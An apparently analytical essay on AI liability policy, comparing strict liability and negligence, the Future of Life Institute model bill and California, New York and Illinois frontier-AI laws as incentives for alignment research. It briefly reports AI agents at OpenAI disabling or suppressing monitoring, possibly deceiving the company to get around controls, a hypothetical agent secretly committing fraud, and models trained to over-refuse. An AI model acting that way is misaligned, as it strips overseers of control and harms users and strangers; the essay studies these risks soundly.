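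Boone reports that Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less. But if California wins, the court could order OpenAI to do specific safety work, whereas damages would only give the company a reason to do it.

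For some incidents, the kind of loss matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, so the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Existing tort law offers that company no remedy. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, favours strict liability for advanced AI but concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to risks of physical harm, not to financial loss or stolen data. A new strict liability rule that kept this limit would give developers little extra reason to study break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

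### What developers already spend, and why

How much a developer spends on safety research depends on what counts as safety research. Suppose a company spends $100 million on evaluations and the alignment of future systems, and another $900 million on training its current models to follow instructions. Both are alignment work in the broad sense, but the instruction training also makes the product easier to sell. The company could truthfully report its safety spending as either $100 million or $1 billion.

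Ramakrishnan reports that some developers devote significant resources to preventing and monitoring for deception and similar behaviour in their models, and that others may not, but gives no amounts. Ramakrishnan does give a figure for total spending, citing an April 2026 report that large American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety procedures, but the published procedures don't show how much a company spends on them.

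Developers also have reasons other than liability to fund alignment research. Customers want models that do what they ask. Investors may worry about safety too. Former OpenAI employees warned in May 2026 that xAI's poor safety record could complicate SpaceX's stock market listing. Several developers have promised governments that they will test for dangerous misuse. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, so some of their companies' spending may reflect that belief.

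As with other products, these motives are weakest when the victims are strangers, such as someone whose bank account an AI agent empties. Strict liability would therefore probably increase research most on harm to strangers.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to judge AI developers' care as narrowly as they judge drivers'. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Similarly, if a developer does all the standard testing and safety training, and a criminal still gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer will probably escape liability. This may be true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

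Such a narrow test would do little to encourage alignment research, because alignment is an unsolved problem. If no established precaution would have prevented a failure, a court that looks only for established precautions can't fault the developer, who then has little legal reason to invent a better one. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the failure anyway, so it would gain from inventing a better precaution or delaying the release until one existed. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) lists more alignment and interpretability research among the measures developers could take in response, along with design changes and more testing before release.

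Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil applies this argument to behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil also argues that a victim who shows that the developer should have run more tests must also show that those tests would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace why the model acted as it did.

Weil helped design SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that would impose a narrower form of strict liability. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails to steal people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer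 had neglected.

### A bill limited to catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a model bill in July 2026 that state legislatures could adopt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it covers general-purpose models that developers train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

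- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

The bill's text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that the hazard was new to science.

The bill's thresholds limit how much research it would encourage. The reported harm from the Hugging Face attack falls far below the thresholds for death, injury and property damage. A developer with $30 billion available for damages also has no further financial reason to prevent losses above that amount. For property damage, the bill would therefore mainly encourage that developer to prevent losses between $1 billion and $30 billion.

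Small accidents could still matter because the bill adds up harm over a year. If courts award $10 million for each death, a developer whose chatbot contributes to 99 deaths in 12 months owes nothing under the bill, but one more death could make it liable for $1 billion. As the total approached 100, the developer would have strong reasons both to find out what was going wrong and to dispute which deaths its chatbot had caused. An internal study of those deaths could help the victims' side in court.

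### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence can't reach a failure that no known precaution would prevent. If a model still poses a large risk after every available precaution, releasing it can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

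Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable would invite punitive damages for releasing the model anyway. By contrast, Weil, in a 2025 article, expects courts to ask whether a company used well-established alignment techniques, not whether it should have built such a system given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

The effect on research depends on which forecast developers believe. Suppose a release carries $100 million of expected harm, and alignment research costing $30 million would reduce it to $40 million. The research saves a strictly liable developer $60 million, so it goes ahead. Under negligence, the value of the research depends on how likely a jury is to find the release careless:

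| Chance that a jury faults the release without the research | Chance with the research | What the research saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | $12 million |
| 50% | 50% | $30 million |
| 50% | 10% | $46 million |

In the first row the developer doesn't do the research, and in the second it only breaks even. In the third, the research also persuades the jury that the developer was careful, so negligence provides a strong incentive too. Ramakrishnan's argument is legally plausible, and the drug cases support it. But a developer must set its research budget years before a court rules on such a release, and until then it may reasonably expect a number closer to the one in the first row.

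Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer negligence from a model's clearly unacceptable behaviour, which would raise these chances for the most obvious failures. A stronger version of this malfunction rule would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

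Strict liability would help if an AI agent stole money on its own initiative, but much less if a criminal used a model's ordinary coding ability, because the model would have done what its user asked. Developers would therefore gain more from research into misbehaviour than into misuse, unless courts also became stricter about misuse.

### Which kinds of work strict liability would fund

Several scholars reject a single liability rule for all AI harm. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects that an AI-enabled treadmill doesn't pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would match the rule to the AI's use and the type of harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that under certain conditions a no-fault scheme modelled on workers' compensation would encourage more safety innovation than negligence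 would.

A developer is more likely to fund safety research that produces results before the harm occurs, changes what the developer does, benefits the developer more than its rivals, and prevents harm whose damages it could afford to pay. The following table applies these four criteria to five kinds of research.

| Kind of work | Results before the harm? | Changes the developer's conduct? | Can it keep the benefit from rivals? | Could it pay for the harm? | Would strict liability fund it? |
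|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations before release | Yes, if the test provokes the failure | Yes | Mostly | Often, but not for catastrophes | Yes, for harm it could pay for |
| Monitoring after release | After the first injuries, before most others | Yes, quickly | Mostly | Usually | Yes, if it still controls the model |
| Fixes for frequent failures | Before most of the harm | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
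| Interpretability | Sometimes | Only if it shows what to change | Partly | Varies | Tools for current models, but less basic research |
| Long-term alignment theory | Uncertain | Perhaps not for years | Rarely | Often not | Very little |

#### Evaluations before release

An evaluation concerns the developer's own model, so the developer keeps most of its value. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a fault that would do $400 million of harm, and an evaluation would reveal the fault in time for a $20 million repair. Under strict liability, the evaluation is worth 0.05 × ($400 million − $20 million) = $19 million to the developer. Under negligence, if victims have a 30% chance of proving that the developer should have run the evaluation, the developer's expected liability for the fault is $120 million, and the evaluation is worth 0.05 × ($120 million − $20 million) = $5 million.

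A developer would pay for a $2 million test under either negligence or strict liability, but would pay for a $10 million test only under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore do less to encourage routine tests than expensive ones that no other developer runs yet. Courts already treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues note.

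A developer would undervalue tests for catastrophic abilities, because it counts only the damages it could pay. If a model might help someone cause $400 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $20 billion, a test that led to a cheap repair would be worth about a twentieth as much to the developer as to society.

#### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can only prevent injuries after the first. If a fault does $10 million of harm a month, and monitoring lets a strictly liable developer correct it after one month instead of twelve, the developer saves $110 million. Under negligence, a developer may also have to pay for harm caused by a slow response. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could fault a company that failed to use readily available monitoring and so missed strong signs of a user's mental distress.

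Readily available methods may not be enough for AI agents, though. If an agent can disable its monitoring system, as OpenAI reported, the developer needs to research how to monitor agents. Strict liability would reward this research before the resulting methods became an industry standard, as long as victims could claim compensation for that kind of harm.

#### Fixes for frequent failures

Frequent failures give the developer plenty of data, and it can see within weeks whether a fix has worked. The harm from each failure is usually small enough for the developer to pay for. Strict liability is therefore well suited to encouraging research on these failures, but it may add little incentive when they already annoy customers. It would add more when they hurt outsiders, provided the losses are large enough for victims to sue over and the law covers them.

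#### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. A tool that shows when a current model is preparing to deceive its user could reduce a developer's liability soon after the developer starts using it. A more basic discovery about how models represent goals might not change any decision for years. Strict liability would probably lead developers to fund the tool but leave much of the basic work to other funders.

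The choice of liability rule may matter most for interpretability research. If Weil is right about the problem of proof, a negligent developer benefits when nobody can explain why its model failed, because victims then struggle to show that better testing would have prevented the injury. Research that explained the failure would remove this protection. A strictly liable developer has less to lose from such research, though the findings could still help victims prove causation or claim punitive damages.

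#### Long-term alignment theory

Long-term alignment theory is the study of how to keep systems much more capable than today's pursuing the goals people intend. Suppose a programme costs $300 million and has a 10% chance of producing, in eight years, a method that would save each of five developers $5 billion in damages. The expected saving is $500 million per developer. A company that requires a 15% annual return values that saving at about $163 million today, so it won't pay for the programme alone. The five companies together value their savings at about $817 million.

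Each company would also prefer to wait for a rival to pay, since researchers usually have to publish a theory before others can check it. If the method mainly prevented disasters so large that each developer could pay only a tenth of the damages, the programme would be worth about $16 million to each. Weil similarly concludes that most developers would probably underinvest in alignment research in general, even if they expected to pay for the harm their systems cause, because so much of the benefit goes to others.

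### Responses that cost less than research

A strictly liable developer wants to reduce its expected damages, and research is only one way to do that. Withdrawing a product or making the model refuse more questions may be cheaper. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse far more often than is good for users.

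Suppose a feature that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases earns its developer $10 million, gives patients another $50 million in benefits, and causes $30 million of harm through wrong diagnoses. Research costing $15 million would cut the harm to $5 million.

| Developer's choice | Result for a strictly liable developer | Result for society |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature as it is | −$20 million | $30 million |
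| Do the research and keep the feature | −$10 million | $40 million |
| Withdraw the feature | 0 | 0 |

The developer withdraws the feature, and nobody does the research. If it could charge $25 million for the feature, leaving patients with $35 million in benefits, it would earn $5 million by doing the research and keeping the feature, so it would do both. Strict liability therefore works best for products whose developers collect much of the benefit. Under negligence, a court might accept the original feature because its benefits exceed its harm, and the developer would then keep it but have no legal reason to do the research.

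Weil and others have suggested subsidies for AI work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from restricting the answers that expose it to lawsuits. To prevent that, the subsidy would have to reward specific abilities in specific circumstances, and few governments could administer such a scheme.

Restricting a model can also increase the value of research. If a developer can't safely release a profitable model until it solves an alignment problem, the lost profits give it a reason to solve the problem quickly. This incentive is more likely for a company's main product than for a minor feature.

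#### Lawyers and contracts

A strictly liable developer might also spend on lawyers instead of alignment research, since it could still contest whether its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan worries that safety staff would also lose influence under strict liability, because thorough testing would not be a defense in court. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its managers that such testing may protect it, even from claims that would bankrupt it.

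Weil and Arnold see this as an advantage because they want developers to ask what would make their systems safe, not what they must do to avoid losing in court. Their argument is stronger for companies that could pay the damages, and Ramakrishnan's for those that couldn't.

A developer can also use contracts to make its business customers bear the cost of lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute says developers often shift this cost to small companies that can do little to test or repair the underlying model. Such a contract moves the incentive to do research away from the company best able to do it. The institute's bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also exempt the customers from the bill's strict liability rule, though they could still be liable for negligence.

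#### Releasing the weights

A developer can publish a model's **weights**, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify it. Outside researchers can then study the model, but the developer can no longer correct every copy. Harm from a downloaded model is also harder to trace, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the cyberattack, so strict liability could give developers a reason to give up control of their models.

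The institute's bill tries to prevent this by making the developer liable for modified versions of the model for five years after release, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm. A developer could argue that nobody had foreseen what someone would do with a modified copy, which brings back the dispute over unknown hazards that strict liability was supposed to avoid. The provision also doesn't help victims who can't identify the model.

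Publishing weights and technical details can create a danger for which no liability rule is likely to hold the publisher responsible. Weil gives the example of a developer whose release helps competitors catch up, which pushes the leading companies to launch their next models too hastily. If one of those models injures someone, the victim can sue the company that launched it but has no realistic claim against the developer whose release created the pressure.

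## Requiring or paying for safety research directly

Some useful research goes unfunded under both negligence and strict liability. In the earlier examples, no developer would pay for long-term alignment theory alone, and a developer would undervalue tests for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can even encourage recklessness, because a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it. If the developer has $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion, a second accident would cost it almost nothing.

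Instead of relying on liability, a legislature can order safety research or pay for it. The right policy depends on whether firms are avoiding learning about risks, hiding what they know, or leaving others to pay for the research.

### Ordering firms to test

Ramakrishnan notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency can require companies to test chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. As passed in 1976, the Act required the agency to find first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. For a little-used chemical, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could order tests, which made the power weakest against hazards nobody suspected.

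Drug regulation avoids this problem by requiring trials before a company can sell a drug, whether or not anyone suspects a danger. But those trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. When Merck turned down a heart study of Vioxx in 2000, the FDA could usually only request studies of drugs already on sale, not require them. In 2007 Congress let the agency order such studies when there are signs of a serious risk. The drug model is better at finding unsuspected hazards, but it delays safe products and makes their developers pay for tests.

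A duty to test must specify how good the test has to be. In the original worked example (in millions of dollars), a complete study was worth 19.6 to society, and a weaker test that missed 35% of severe hazards was worth 9.8. Suppose the study costs 5 and the weaker test costs 1:

| | Net gain to society | Net gain to a firm judged by what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Complete study | 14.6 | −3 |
| Weaker test | 8.8 | 3.8 |

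If the law requires the firm to test its product but doesn't specify which test, the firm will choose the weaker one. It will choose the stronger test only if the expected fine for using the weaker one exceeds 6.8. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine itself must exceed 13.6.

A firm can also follow every rule while ignoring what worries its own engineers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The paper recommends that AI developers document how they weigh risks and why they accept them. An inspector could then see which concerns a company had dismissed, but a victim's lawyer could see them too, so the company would have a reason to write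 down as little as the rules allow.

A duty to examine existing records is easier to enforce than a duty to discover new hazards. A legislature could require regular searches like the one in which Anthropic found its earlier break-ins, and an inspector could repeat a sample of those searches to catch some of what the developer missed.

### Penalising firms that did not look

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer has wrongfully injured someone and either took no reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or didn't hire competent, independent evaluators to investigate such risks periodically.

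Extra damages could make up for victims who never sue. In the earlier example, where victims collected for only half of accidents, research was worth 10 to a strictly liable firm. If a court doubled the damages for firms that had not investigated, an uninformed firm would take medium care and expect to pay 35.6. An informed firm would still expect to pay 12, so research would be worth 23.6. That is slightly more than the 19.6 it would then be worth to society, because the threat of double damages would have made the uninformed firm more careful.

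A court can add the extra damages only if the victim wins the case. An ignorant firm judged only by what it knew usually owes nothing, so doubling its damages would change nothing. The penalty can therefore work under strict liability, or where failing to investigate is itself negligent, but not where firms are judged only by what they knew, which is where they have the strongest reason to stay ignorant.

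Ramakrishnan would also consider making directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if the developer had not used independent evaluators. They may still have a lot to lose when the company is close to bankruptcy. A director with $50 million who sees a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a catastrophe has an expected loss of only $5,000, but the company pays for the evaluations, so even this small risk may persuade the director to approve them. The same incentive could lead directors to buy reassuring reports. The law would have to define independence carefully, since evaluators depend on developers for access to the models.

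Another of Ramakrishnan's proposals would penalise a developer that lacked a specific precaution already in use at a comparable company, if the precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. A court could apply this rule without speculating about a study that nobody did. The rule would spread known precautions but give developers little reason to be the first to use a new one.

Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but now doubts that any change to liability can fully overcome developers' reasons not to investigate risks. Instead, Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate, and to let government officials or independent firms check their work before anyone is hurt.

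### Getting findings out of the company

If a firm already knows about a hazard, requiring it to run another test may achieve little. A legislature can instead require the firm to report what happened, protect people who report voluntarily, or make the findings less damaging to the firm in court.

#### Mandatory incident reports

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting requirements to greater liability for many AI risks. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret for years because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments and insurers would know much more about which safeguards work if reporting had begun twenty years earlier.

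Reports of accidents can reveal a pattern that no single company could see, but they come after the harm. A developer can also reduce the number of incidents it must report by monitoring its models less. Like a duty to disclose test results, a duty to report accidents works better when developers are also required to look for problems.

#### Voluntary reports of near misses

A mandatory reporting system needs a clear threshold, which leaves out many near misses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the United States have both mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for other reports. It models the database on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes identifying details from reports by pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report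 their own unintentional violations.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual failure might identify one of them. The database would probably receive more reports from the many businesses that use AI agents than from the developers.

#### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer can't punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.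 If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These rules help against concealment but do less about ignorance. An engineer who believes the company should have run a certain test may have no evidence of a specific danger, because nobody ran it. This law would then protect the engineer only if skipping the test was illegal, for example because the company had promised the test in its published safety framework. A company that wanted to avoid leaks could also let fewer employees see worrying results.

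#### Limits on evidence

American courts generally don't let victims use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. A legislature could extend similar protection to voluntary safety research.

In the earlier example of a product that would cause $100 million in harm, running a study and adding a warning raised a strictly liable company's expected damages from $10 million to $16 million, because the study helped the remaining victims prove the cause. If a court excluded the study from evidence, those victims would again have a 10% chance of proving the cause, and the company would expect to pay $2 million. The study and warning would then save it $8 million instead of costing it $6 million.

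But if the same protection covered a company that ran the study and changed nothing, its expected damages would fall from $80 million to $10 million. The law should therefore protect a study only if the company acted promptly on the findings. Even then, most of the people harmed despite the warning would receive no compensation. Giving regulators and other researchers access to the findings would preserve some of the research's public value.

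### Paying for research that rivals can copy

None of these tools gives a company much reason to fund a discovery that its rivals can use for free. Faure and colleagues suggest, as a rough division, that the law can leave research on a hazard to a firm if the research costs little compared with what the firm would gain. If it costs more than any one firm would gain, a central body may have to provide it.

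Research by a central body costs less when many firms need the answer to the same question, but firms are better placed to do the research when the evidence comes from their own products, as with the insulin pump records. In AI, a public institute might develop a general method for detecting deception, which each developer would then use to test its own models. To find new hazards itself, the institute would need access to developers' models and records.

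It would also need protection from lobbying, since the public is unlikely to notice a study that an agency chose not to do. Faure and colleagues suggest dividing powers between agencies or departments and giving outsiders a way to challenge a refusal to investigate.

#### Public institutes and grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and funds outside research. Ramakrishnan cites its December 2025 report, which documented rapid gains in abilities that matter for safety. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research backed by other governments, charities and companies. The fund began with £15 million, a tiny fraction of what large technology companies spend on AI.

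California's SB 53 sets up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give researchers outside the large companies the computing power they need. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to AGORA.

#### Shared research and levies

Industries can also pay for research together. Trout and colleagues want insurers to form a research body that would study failures affecting many AI agents at once and develop shared safety methods, much as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety does for cars. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the dangers of electricity, and the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled malpractice claims into medical guidance that helped reduce deaths sharply. Both dealt with accidents that had already begun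 to happen, so they are better precedents for reducing familiar AI failures than for discovering new ones.

If funding is voluntary, each company can wait for the others to pay. The earlier alignment programme cost $300 million and was worth about $163 million to each of five developers. A compulsory levy of $60 million on each developer would cover the cost and leave each about $103 million better off.

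If the programme mainly prevented disasters for which developers could pay only a tenth of the damages, it would be worth about $16 million to each developer. The same levy would then leave each of them $44 million worse off, even though society still gained. They would have good reason to oppose it, so the government should not let them decide whether there is a levy or which research it funds.

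The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. The fee doesn't fund research, but the state could add a research levy to it.

#### Prizes

A prize suits a problem whose solution is easy to recognise but hard to find. The government pays only for success and doesn't have to judge in advance which team is most promising. It could, for example, offer a prize for a monitoring method that catches a specified share of an AI agent's attempts to disable its controls.

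Prizes are less suitable for slow and uncertain research. The alignment programme would take eight years and probably fail, so a company that required the same 15% annual return as before would fund it only for a prize of at least about $9.2 billion. A grant would cost the government $300 million now, but the government would lose that money if the programme failed. The government can't describe in advance a hazard that nobody has imagined, but it could offer a bounty for any previously unknown failure above a certain severity, with judges deciding what qualifies.

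### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. The laws' strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Testing | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model | Publish a safety framework | Same as California, with the framework due from 1 January 2028 |
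| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law was originally tougher. It required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Later amendments, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, brought it closer to California's law. From 2028 a state agency will publish an annual report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*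 (2026).

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 is the first in America to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework and publication rules, not whether the model is safe. If the framework omits a hazard, the auditor has no duty to look for it.

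None of the three laws clearly obliges a developer to search for hazards outside its own framework. California and Illinois require the framework to address catastrophic risks, which they define as "foreseeable and material" risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that encourages individual users to kill themselves falls outside this definition. The purpose stated in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* likewise refers to care in proportion to "foreseeable risks".

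California and Illinois require developers to review their frameworks every year, so a newly discovered risk of a covered kind should eventually lead to changes. But both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises an ambitious search for unknown hazards takes on a legal risk that a company with a vague framework avoids.

The Hugging Face attack shows how narrow the reporting duties are. Of the three laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. The reported harm was far too small to count as a catastrophe, so OpenAI probably had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would not meet that test.

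The fines are also small. In the example of the weaker test, a firm saved $6.8 million by avoiding the complete study, so a $1 million fine would not change its choice. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The law can make existing safety work more visible, but it gives a reluctant developer little financial reason to do more.

### Choosing a tool

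A legislator can work through these questions for each kind of hazard:

1. **Does anyone already know about it?** If the knowledge is public, require firms to check published findings and their own records. If a firm is hiding it, use incident reports and whistleblower protection.
2. **Could research find it at a reasonable price?** If not, don't order a test. Require monitoring after release and fast reporting of the first signs.
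3. **Is the best evidence inside the firm?** If so, and the firm avoids looking, require a test of a stated quality. Add extra damages only where victims could win a case against an ignorant firm.
4. **Does fear of lawsuits stop the firm from investigating?** Limit the use of voluntary research in court, on condition that the firm acts on the findings and shares them with the regulator.
5. **Would rivals get much of the benefit?** Fund the work through a levy or public grants. Use a prize if judges could recognise success and the work would not take many years.
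6. **Could the harm bankrupt the firm?** Require independent tests before release, and use public money or a levy for research that the firm would undervalue.
7. **Is the hazard one that nobody can yet describe?** Pay outsiders to search broadly, give them access to the product, and offer bounties for serious failures that existing tests miss.
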